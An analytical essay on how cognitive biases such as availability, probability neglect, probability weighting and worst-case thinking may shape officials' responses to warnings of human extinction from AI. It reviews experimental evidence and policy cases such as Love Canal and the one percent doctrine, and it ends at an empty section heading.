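# Probability neglect, availability and worst-case thinking in how officials judge catastrophic AI risk

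## The judgment officials are asked to make, and the psychology used to explain it

Some AI researchers and company heads warn that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans, and some of them put a probability on it. These warnings reach officials, meaning the ministers, legislators, civil servants, military officers and political staff who make or prepare public decisions. These officials have to decide what to do about a harm that has never happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge rare events, and writers on policy use their findings to explain why officials do too much or too little about such dangers.

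Suppose an official hears that AI has perhaps a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. There is no past case to consult, and experts disagree, some of them about whether this could happen at all. The official must also deal with harms that are already under way, such as fraud and lost jobs, and constituents write letters about each of these. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay on how US agencies weigh extreme risks, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagined a policymaker in almost this position and observed that a common response is to ignore the problem.

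The 10 percent figure has some basis in published estimates, which Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, reviewed in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that AI pursuing the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe at about 10 percent, but over a century rather than a decade. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Leigh also explained why such figures differ from ordinary risk statistics. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, and governments can use long records of fires to decide how many firefighters to hire. For extinction, analysts rely on sparse evidence, models and expert judgment.

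### Expected loss

The textbook way to compare different kinds of harm is by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a hazard gives each of 200 million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, the expected loss is 400 deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) used these numbers in *Probability Neglect* to point out that a risk each person can sensibly ignore may still deserve a regulator's attention.

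If the hazard were instead a single event with a 1 in 500,000 chance of killing all 200 million people at once, the expected loss would still be 400 deaths. But almost certainly nobody would die, whereas roughly 400 people die in the first case. An official who weighs extinction against present harms faces the same contrast on a much larger scale. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance means 800,000. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) made the general point, with AI in mind, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

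To choose a policy by expected loss, an official needs to know the probability of the harm, which is in dispute, and how far a given measure would lower it. A licensing law that cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would save 8 million lives in expectation, but it may be very hard to tell in advance whether a law would do that or leave the risk at 10 percent. Expected loss is still useful as a standard. If a harm becomes ten times as likely and nothing else changes, it should count for ten times as much, and several of the biases below are departures from that proportion.

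### Availability

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they can do without statistics. This usually works reasonably well, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In one experiment, people heard a recorded list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Some listeners wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the very famous names, which was the smaller group. In a second experiment, 152 people judged whether each of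 five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. All five appear more often in third place, but 105 people judged that most of them appear more often in first place, because words that begin with a letter such as K are easier to think of.

The experimenters could find the right answers to these tasks by counting. Counting can't settle the chances of a war, recession or divorce, and Tversky and Kahneman were openly speculating about how people judge them. They suggested that when an event has no relevant past, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems impossible or nearly so if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if one especially compelling story does. Human extinction through AI is an event of this kind, so the part of the paper most relevant to it reports no experiments.

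### Probability weighting

An official who hears an extinction warning may not have to form a probability at all, because the warning arrives with one attached. A different distortion can then set in. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose, over three one-hour sessions, between gambles with stated odds and sure sums of money. From the choices they worked out how much weight each probability carried. Low probabilities counted for more than their face value, and moderate and high ones for less. For losses they fitted this curve:

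w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it carries in the decision, and g sets how far the curve bends. When g is 1, there is no distortion and w(p) equals p. The median value of g for losses was 0.69.

For a probability of 1 percent, 0.01 raised to the power 0.69 is 0.042, and 0.99 raised to the same power is 0.993. Their sum, 1.035, raised to the power 1/0.69 is 1.051. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so a 1 percent chance carries a weight of about 4 percent. The same steps for 10 percent give 0.204 divided by 1.200, or about 17 percent. Both probabilities are overweighted, and the tenfold difference between them shrinks to about fourfold. If advisers revise the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent down to 1 percent, an official's concern falls by nine-tenths if it follows expected loss, but only by about three-quarters if it follows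 the curve.

The 4 percent figure is only a rough guide, though. Tversky and Kahneman say the curve fits well between 5 and 95 percent, so the figure for 1 percent is an extrapolation. They tested only two gambles with a 1 percent chance of loss, and the results were inconsistent. The median student treated a 1 percent chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, when the expected loss was $2. For a 1 percent chance of losing $400, the equivalent was $14, when the expected loss was $4. Very small probabilities, they wrote, can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The students were also judging hypothetical sums of a few hundred dollars, with exact, undisputed odds.

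The weight people give a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, which works against their overweighting of small probabilities. On the fitted values, a loss a thousand times larger counts as only about 440 times worse. The experiment did not test deaths, but if something similar holds for them, an official could give a remote catastrophe too much weight for its probability and too little for its scale.

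### Probability neglect and worst-case thinking

Probability neglect is reacting to how bad an outcome is while hardly responding to how likely it is. Sunstein, who named it, argued that strong emotion makes it much worse, and drew on experiments about electric shocks and arsenic in drinking water.

Worst-case thinking means choosing a response based on the worst possible outcome, regardless of its probability. Its formal version is the maximin rule, under which the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst result is least bad.

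In the earlier example, the official's advisers revise the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. Under probability weighting, the official's concern falls by about three-quarters, while under probability neglect it barely falls. Under maximin it does not fall at all, because the worst outcome is still extinction.

Probability neglect and worst-case thinking look much alike from outside. But neglect is a lapse, and describing the same danger more calmly should restore some attention to probability. Worst-case thinking can be a policy that an official who isn't frightened writes down and defends. One such policy is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Anyone who follows maximin takes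 B, even if the chance of the bullet is one in ten million.

That sounds absurd when the odds are known, but the rule has respectable defenders when they are not. In the essay *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions that favour it: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser gives up little by playing safe, and the other options include an outcome one can hardly accept. AI might well meet the first and the third. The second is harder to meet because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating AI's worst cases would mean giving up very large gains in money, health and safety.

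Another way to distinguish probability weighting from neglect is to change how the harm is described while keeping the odds the same. The curve above depends only on probability. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) note that prospect theory, on which the curve is based, gives no reason on its own to expect people to respond very differently to the same odds when the harm or its description changes. So if officials distinguish 1 percent from 10 percent in a dry briefing but not in a gruesome one, they are showing neglect. If the gap between their responses to the two probabilities shrinks by the same amount in both briefings, weighting is the better explanation.

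Availability works at an earlier point than probability neglect or worst-case thinking. It changes people's estimates of how likely something is, whereas in probability neglect people hardly consider likelihood. Sunstein conceded that in practice it will often be hard to know whether availability or probability neglect is driving behaviour. This is a serious problem for anybody studying officials, because a legislator who backs a drastic bill after watching a frightening demonstration may have raised their estimate of the risk or stopped caring what the estimate is, and the vote looks the same either way. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask the legislator for their estimate.

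### One body of research, two opposite complaints

Writers, often the same ones, cite this research to show both that officials overreact to remote catastrophes and that they underreact. Zeckhauser and Sunstein began a paper on overreaction by granting that availability can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether relevant events come to mind. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Sunstein used availability in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* to explain why some people, remembering false alarms, ignore official warnings. Phillips-Robins cites psychologists on the tendency to ignore small probabilities and events outside one's experience, which is nearly the opposite of what the weighting curve would suggest.

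Both predictions date back to Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper. In its closing pages, they remarked that a film about an accidental nuclear war can make such a war seem more likely. They also quoted a study of flood plains whose author thought that residents could not imagine floods unlike any they had seen.

Availability explains officials' responses to AI risk a little too easily. It can attribute one official's support for a ban to watching too many films, and another's decision to set a warning aside to having no disaster to remember. An explanation that fits any response explains little unless researchers specify beforehand when each error should appear.

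Research on flooding and other hazards, collected in *Large Risks with Low Probabilities* (Tyszka and Zielonka, 2017), suggests that whether people give an unlikely risk too much or too little weight depends on the size of the loss, their experience, how they search for information and their emotions. Insurance experiments that Sunstein reviewed suggest that below a certain probability, people treat a risk as zero and pay little or nothing to insure against it, while above it they pay far more than the expected loss. If officials behave the same way, two of them with only slightly different estimates of the danger from AI could respond in opposite extremes, neither in proportion to the risk.

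Calling something an overreaction also assumes that there is a correct reaction. A costly licensing regime may seem like panic to someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion, and negligently weak to someone who puts it at 10 percent. Experiments with known odds can show that people misuse probabilities, but they cannot establish the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is unknown.

Four explanations could account for how officials respond. The first is that vivid worst cases frighten them into doing too much, in the spirit of the one percent doctrine, Dick Cheney's reported rule that a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic threat calls for the same response as a certainty. The second is that they discount disasters they have never seen, since people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than when they read the odds (the description-experience gap).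 The third is that bias matters less than incentives and loyalties, such as what voters reward, what a party wants, and who gets the blame. The fourth is that officials are right to distrust the probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the numbers lack the justification policymaking requires, which supports this view.

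## The view that vivid worst cases make officials overreact

Sunstein published *Probability Neglect* in the year after the September 11 attacks, when many Americans had stopped flying and some were buying gas masks or rushing to get antibiotics against anthrax. He argued that fear makes people neglect probability, and that governments may regulate heavily as a result. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argued that people who neglect probability will usually overreact, because life today is fairly safe and most events terrible enough to frighten people are also very unlikely. They expected officials to overreact too, either because voters press them to or because they are prone to the same mistake.

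This argument only works if the danger is remote. Someone who ignores probability will respond much the same to a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-three danger, and a response that suits the first will be far too weak for the second. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge this in a footnote. So evidence that officials neglect probability would not show that they are overreacting to AI.

### Shocks, cash and arsenic

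The best-known evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others imagined one with a chance of a $20 penalty. They said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median price was $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

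Anyone going by expected loss would pay 99 times as much for the 99 percent chance as for the 1 percent chance. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve, with their value of g for losses, gives the 99 percent chance about 24 times the weight of the 1 percent chance. The cash prices, at 18 to 1, are fairly close to that ratio, but the shock prices, at 1.4 to 1, are far below it.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein also report that people would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a shock that was certain, which is about the size of the cash penalty. The median price therefore rose by $7 between no chance and a 1 percent chance, by only $3 between 1 and 99 percent, and by almost $10 for the last percentage point. Rottenstreich and Hsee had predicted this kind of pattern, because they thought that when an outcome stirs feeling, the weighting curve becomes steeper at both ends and flatter in the middle. On that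 reading, people do notice probability, but mainly the difference between impossible and possible, and between likely and certain.

The prices at 99 percent are hard to explain with a theory of overreaction. Participants considered a certain shock about as bad as a certain $20 penalty, yet at 99 percent they would pay only $10 to avoid the shock and $18 to avoid the penalty. They offered too little to avoid a shock they were almost sure to receive.

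If officials think about AI in this way, they will respond mostly to the mere possibility of extinction. Once they accept that it is possible, it will matter little whether an adviser puts the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

For a more realistic test, Sunstein used arsenic in drinking water. Three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration had proposed cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration suspended the new limit, then reinstated it after a public outcry. Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic. Some were given a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and others 1 in 100,000. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Zeckhauser and Sunstein put the same questions to 67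 Harvard law students in 2008. The average amounts were as follows.

| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $212 | $250 | 1.2 |

At both Chicago and Harvard, the gruesome description weakened the effect of probability, as the theory predicts. The difference between the two descriptions was statistically significant at Harvard but not at Chicago, although the four Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each.

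The answer sheet may have produced part of the result. Students chose from seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more". A student who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not show a tenfold increase for the larger one, because there was no box for $2,000. The gruesome description raised the amounts students would pay to remove the smaller risk, so it also left more of them without room on the scale to show such an increase.

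Even the plain description never produced close to a tenfold difference in price. Sunstein describes an experiment by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, even though the risks weren't described in gruesome terms. Each person saw only one of the risks, and few people can tell whether such a number is large or small without another to compare it with. That is a problem of arithmetic as much as fear, and an official briefed on a single estimate of AI risk could have the same problem.

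Zeckhauser and Sunstein also ran an electric shock study in which the shocks might be real. They asked 70 students from the same Harvard class how much money they would demand to accept a shock. A student whose price was below the experimenters' own would take part and be paid the experimenters' price, so nobody gained by exaggerating. Some students faced a certain shock and others a 1 percent chance of one, either straight after class or a year later. For a shock that day, the median demand was $50 at both probabilities. For a shock in a year, it was $100 if the shock was certain and $50 if it had a 1 percent chance. The difference between the two probabilities was not statistically significant in either case.

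The experimenters had expected a year of waiting to make students more anxious and raise their price, but it didn't. They still counted the similar prices for 1 and 100 percent as evidence of probability neglect. Equal medians for risks a hundredfold apart are striking, but the experiment included no comparison with a cash loss, so it doesn't show that emotion caused the result. A student who wouldn't bother with such an experiment for less than $50 would name that price at either probability.

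### Later tests of the emotional explanation

Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper also tested prizes. Most participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either prize was certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 percent chance of getting their choice. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat the paper's findings. The original experiment had 40 participants and the new one had more than 7,000. In the replication, 51 percent chose the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 percent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original. The replication did not cover the shock result and so does not refute it, but the failure makes it harder to trust a small experiment from the same paper.

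An experiment with real shocks found a less dramatic effect. At a hospital in Atlanta, 37 volunteers chose between pairs of painful shocks, a stronger one with a lower chance and a weaker one with a higher chance. The median value of g that fitted their choices was 0.685, almost exactly the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman had found for imaginary losses of money, so the volunteers distorted probability no more than people do with money. But they had seen every combination of shock and probability several times before choosing, and the smallest chance was one in six, so the experiment has little bearing on a 1 percent risk that nobody has experienced.

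McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fear. People can roughly multiply $20 by 1 percent, but a shock gives them no obvious number to multiply. They may therefore respond weakly to the odds of any outcome not expressed in money, whether or not it frightens them.

In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested this with 82 students in Basel. Each student first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of medicines, for example one with a 15 percent chance of fever and one with a 10 percent chance of diarrhoea. They also chose between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student had named for it. Someone who considered only value and probability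 would make the same choice in both versions, but the students did so only 55 percent of the time.

The researchers then asked which rule best fitted each student's choices. For money, 95 percent of the students in the main comparison fitted prospect theory, and none fitted maximin, which ignores probability. For side effects, 31 percent fitted maximin, 29 percent fitted prospect theory and 40 percent fitted neither. For half of the students, the researchers printed the student's own price next to each side effect, but this made no significant difference. This suggests that students didn't treat side effects differently from money only because a side effect such as fever has no number attached.

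Suter and colleagues' study is better evidence for probability neglect than the original shock experiment because it follows each person through 88 choices. It also found that, within the money gambles alone, people attended less to probability when the sums were large enough to upset them. But even in the condition most favourable to the theory, fewer than a third of the students behaved as if probability did not matter, whereas Zeckhauser and Sunstein had written that "most people" will pay an amount that varies little with the odds when a hazard stirs strong emotions.

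People's decisions can also reflect the odds of a loss even when their worry does not. Sunstein cites an experiment in which people named the most they would pay for risky investments. The odds of a loss affected their prices but had little effect on how worried they said they were. An official might likewise be as worried by a 1 percent chance of extinction as by a 10 percent chance and still recommend different policies. A minister's frightened speech is therefore weak evidence of probability neglect.

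### From private fear to public policy

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein tried to explain how individual fears can lead a government to pass a law. When people hear an alarming story, they can picture the danger more easily, so they think it more likely and repeat the story, and the next listeners hear it from more people. Some join in because they take everyone else's alarm as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, because questioning a danger to children, for example, can make them look callous. Kuran and Sunstein called this process an availability cascade. Campaigners can start one deliberately, and by the end politicians may face an almost unanimous public in which few people have examined the evidence themselves.

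Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In the late 1970s news reports linked the waste to illness among the residents. The local health department publicised controlled studies that found little evidence of harm, but this did nothing to calm people. Lois Gibbs, who led the residents' campaign, wrote that the numbers "had no meaning". Zeckhauser and Sunstein retell from her book how one mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of figures, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die. The alarm helped to produce the Superfund Act of 1980, a national law on abandoned waste sites. Zeckhauser and Sunstein complain that the law did not reflect careful thought about how likely the sites were to hurt anybody.

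They also say that they reach no final conclusion about what the government should have done. That reservation matters because the chemicals were really there, and studies that find little evidence of harm in a small neighbourhood can miss a real effect. A mother with three sick children had some reason to distrust those studies. A cascade explains how a belief spreads so fast, but it can spread true warnings as well as false ones.

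Who causes a danger also seems to matter. Sunstein reports experiments in which people responded the same way to risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 when the source was nuclear waste, which other people had imposed on them. They did distinguish between levels of risk when the source was radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. The researchers estimated that outrage at the source had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. A handful of companies are building advanced AI, and most of the people it might kill never agreed to it, so people would probably respond to its risks as they did to those from nuclear waste.

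Once the public is alarmed, an official has to be seen to do something. Anthony Patt and Zeckhauser used the term "action bias" for the tendency to act where no sensible weighing of costs and benefits supports it. They thought it most likely when someone can take credit for acting. Blame for failing to act also pushes officials to act, as the Bush administration found with arsenic. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2010) gives airport security as an example. Screeners regularly miss weapons in tests, and long queues may persuade some travellers to drive, which is much more dangerous than flying. Sunstein and Zeckhauser still see some value in visible action because it reassures people. They compare it to the sound of a police horse's hooves at night, which reassures people more than a squad car does, though the car catches more criminals.

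Officials have also tried to guard against this bias in themselves. The US government once required agencies to describe the worst case when assessing a project's environmental effects. Environmental groups wanted this partly because a frightening scenario would stick in people's minds. The government later dropped the requirement, apparently for the same reason, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989. Agencies must still consider unlikely events unless they are entirely remote and speculative. Whether human extinction from AI is too remote and speculative to consider depends largely on which experts an agency believes.

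### The one percent doctrine

A famous case of officials acting on a worst case began in a secret briefing, with no public outcry. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, at the White House in November 2001 about a meeting between Pakistani nuclear scientists and Osama bin Laden. Cheney replied that if there was a 1 percent chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". He added that the issue was the response, not analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence.

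Tenet flew to Pakistan to press its president, Pervez Musharraf, and Pakistani officials questioned the scientists. Nobody has found evidence that al-Qaeda obtained a nuclear weapon. According to Suskind, Cheney's rule guided the administration for years afterwards, including in its decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

Cheney named a probability and said that it should not affect the response. This makes the doctrine a clear case of worst-case thinking adopted as policy, rather than probability neglect in Sunstein's sense.

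For the trip to Pakistan, the doctrine was unnecessary. Suppose that a terrorist's nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 people. A 1 percent chance of that is an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, and a flight and some interrogations are a small price for reducing it. The doctrine only makes a difference when the response is itself very harmful. Call the probability of the threat p, the harm it would do H, the share of that harm that a response would prevent r, and the harm done by the response C. Acting reduces the expected loss if

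C < p × r × H

Treating a 1 percent chance as a certainty sets p to 1 instead of 0.01, which raises the acceptable harm a hundredfold. Even if the response is sure to work (r = 1), the true limit in this example is 1,000 deaths, but under the doctrine it is 100,000. A war that killed 20,000 people would pass Cheney's test, yet it would kill 19,000 more people than it could be expected to save. A government that fought such a war over each of a hundred separate 1 percent threats would kill 2 million people and, on average, prevent one attack that would have killed 100,000.

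The case for a response weakens further if the response itself carries a small chance of catastrophe. A war, for example, might have a 1 percent chance of letting nuclear material fall into terrorists' hands. Under Cheney's rule, officials must respond to that risk too as if it were certain, so the rule both requires the war and forbids it. They can follow the rule only by applying it to the threat they are discussing and ignoring it when they consider the risks of their response.

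The Iraq war killed more than 100,000 civilians, and American inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that the U.S. government had described. Zeckhauser and Sunstein write that any full explanation of the war would point in part to action bias and probability neglect. But they offer no evidence about what probabilities the decision-makers had in mind, and some of the public record suggests a different explanation. Cheney said in an August 2002 speech that there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Either he believed this and had badly overestimated a probability, which is a different mistake from ignoring one, or he didn't believe it and was promoting a policy he had chosen on other grounds.

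The same administration did not treat other small chances of disaster as certainties. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases, citing its cost to the American economy and gaps in climate science. The administration accepted incomplete evidence as a reason to wait on climate change but not on terrorism. Sunstein makes this comparison at length in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007).

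Officials' selective use of the doctrine is a strong objection to it as a principle, but a weaker one to the psychological theory. Sunstein can reply that the theory predicts this selectivity, because after September 11 people could picture a terrorist attack far more easily than a warmer climate. A sceptic can reply that officials invoke the worst case when it supports what they or their backers already want. The terrorism and climate examples can't settle this, because for the Bush administration the vivid danger was also the politically convenient one. A better test would be a danger that is vivid but inconvenient to act on.

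### When a small chance justifies a large response

A large response to a 1 percent risk can still be justified. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 million deaths. By the inequality above, a fully effective response is worthwhile if it does less harm than that. The doctrine would still set this limit 100 times too high, but for most policies the error would make no difference. Compulsory safety testing, or a delay of a few months before a company trains a stronger model, would do far less harm than either limit allows, so it would be worthwhile if it removed the whole risk.

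No single measure is likely to do that. Suppose a testing law removed a thousandth of the danger. If the risk were 1 percent, the law would save 80,000 lives in expectation, and most governments would spend a lot to achieve that. If the risk were one in a million, it would save eight. Two officials who disagree about such a law may just have different estimates of p and r.

Extinction also differs from the other examples in being permanent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. Zeckhauser and Sunstein blame the reaction to the accident for a 30-year halt in building new nuclear plants, and argue that the coal and oil plants built in their place surely did more damage to health. The accident was not the only cause of the halt, since utilities had begun to cancel reactor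 orders several years before it. Even if the halt was a serious mistake, later governments could reconsider it. The defenders of strong precautions are right that the permanence of extinction favours acting early, but it favours some precautions more than others. A parliament can repeal a testing requirement, whereas a world authority with the power to stop AI research anywhere might prove hard to dismantle.

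Precautions against unlikely disasters are hard to judge in hindsight. If governments respond sensibly to a hundred separate 1 percent dangers, about 99 of the responses will later look like a waste. Zeckhauser and Sunstein acknowledge this problem when they discuss the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed only a few people and led to very expensive precautions. They say the United States may simply have been lucky, but reply that a pattern of excess appears across dozens of cases. However, they chose the cases they describe, including shark attacks and a scare over a pesticide on apples, to illustrate overreaction. To show that officials overreact in general, they would need to start from a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes, including warnings that officials ignored.

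### The argument against AI extinction warnings

Critics of extinction warnings have also objected to the harm that the response could do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to prevent catastrophe by keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that such policies would concentrate power and create single points of failure, leaving society less able to cope when something goes wrong. They prefer measures that would be useful whether or not the worst forecasts are right, such as requiring companies to report incidents. In the terms used above, they think C is large and r is small, perhaps even negative. US Vice President J. D. Vance made a broader complaint at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that such conferences are often too risk averse about new technology and that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it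 was taking off.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could be correct even if every supporter of strict controls had weighed the odds carefully, and showing that they were all terrified would not prove it. The argument counts against restricting who may build advanced models, but hardly at all against testing them.

The psychological charge, that fear of a vivid worst case has stopped officials from thinking about probability, is harder to support. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observed that public figures and campaigners often describe tragic outcomes and rarely quote probabilities, which would do little for their cause. People who warn about AI often do quote probabilities. If the theory is right, those numbers have little effect on officials. That is easy enough to test, but critics who haven't tested it are guessing at how officials think.

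Extinction from AI may also not be vivid in the way this view requires. The students in the experiments could imagine a shock or a cancer, and residents of Love Canal had sick children living down the street. Ministers mostly hear about AI risk through arguments and estimates. Films can supply images, as *The China Syndrome* did with its story of a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, but that film came out in the same month as the real accident at Three Mile Island.

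Worst-case thinking does not always lead to caution about AI, either. An official might fear that a hostile country will build overwhelmingly powerful AI first, and put the chance at 1 percent. Under Cheney's rule, that official should race ahead as if it were certain, while a colleague who applies the rule to the risk of human extinction should insist on stopping.

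## The view that officials discount disasters they have never seen

Other writers expect officials to do too little about extinction warnings, because people struggle to take a disaster seriously when nothing like it has happened. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener explained in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) how this could be true even if people overreact to terrorism. The public is often more worried than experts after a shocking event that everyone has seen. But Wiener thought that experts are usually more worried than the public about catastrophes so rare that nobody remembers one, and that governments neglect these dangers.

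The judge Richard Posner made a similar case in *Catastrophe* (2004), a book about asteroid strikes, engineered plagues, intelligent machines and other threats to humanity. He argued that imagining something outside one's experience takes effort, and that people avoid this effort as they avoid other burdens. He complained that NASA was spending only about $4 million a year looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth.

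Experience of smaller disasters may make officials more likely to discount larger ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of extinction, argued in a 2008 essay on bias and global risks that people treat the worst event they have lived through as a limit on what can happen. Levees, for example, keep out ordinary floods, so people who live behind them take fewer precautions and lose more when a large flood comes over the top. An official who has dealt with AI-assisted fraud might likewise assume that future harms from AI will be about the same size.

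In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that policymakers may plan only for the harms that come to mind first. Nobody can remember human extinction, so it is unlikely to be one of those harms. They did not test this. They also expect people who see many headlines about AI and extinction to start believing them.

The psychologist Elke Weber asked in 2006 why global warming did not frighten people more. Most people had learned about it from reports and statistics, which in her view rarely produce the gut-level worry that makes people act. Sunstein suggested in The New Republic that people may also dismiss a worst case because they hate thinking about it, and that complacency can spread through a group. A frightening prospect might therefore lead some officials to overreact and others to put it out of mind.

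Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther's *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017) is about why people fail to prepare for disasters. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) summarises the cycle the book describes, in which people ignore a danger until it strikes, pay it great attention for a while, and then forget how bad it was. The US government estimated that only 17 percent of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance. Many of the rest presumably considered buying it afterwards, but nobody could take precautions after human extinction.

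### How people learn that something is rare

Much of the experimental support for this view comes from work on the description-experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two options. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and had to work out the odds by pressing them. Each press showed one possible result, and these students could press as often as they liked before choosing a button to play for real money.

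In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, with each point worth 2 cents. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. It was taken by 36 percent of the students who had read the odds and 72 percent of those who had learned them by pressing the buttons. Across six such problems, the share of students choosing a given option differed between the two groups by an average of 36 percentage points. In every problem, the students who learned from the buttons chose as if the rare result mattered less.

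These students pressed a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 percent chance (0.9^7) of never seeing a result that occurs 10 percent of the time. Of the 25 button-pressers who faced the choice above, 12 saw the large loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent.

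Hertwig and colleagues thought this might explain some disagreements between doctors and parents. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen a seizure. An official who has heard many warnings and seen no disaster follow is like the doctor.

The gap is usually smaller than in the Haifa experiment. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and even larger when the rare result was rarer. It almost disappeared on the same measure when both options were gambles.

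Officials can see a decision about AI either way. A minister who weighs the certain cost of a testing law against a small chance of disaster is choosing between a sure loss and a gamble, and the gap is widest in that kind of choice. But a minister who thinks strict rules might let a hostile country get ahead sees a choice between two gambles, and the experiments give little reason to expect a gap there.

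Researchers also disagree about what causes the description-experience gap. In 36 percent of the trials that Wulff and colleagues examined, people stopped before they had seen every possible result. But the gap persisted in experiments designed so that what people saw matched the true odds. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes, including poor memory and a dislike of unknown odds. Only one, seeing too few rare events, produced a significant gap by itself. When people saw a representative sample, they gave rare events too much weight, much as people do when they read the odds.

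If Cubitt and colleagues are right, experience mostly leaves people without information about rare events, rather than making them careless about them. Long records can supply that information for floods, as they do for house fires, but not for extinction.

### A career without a disaster

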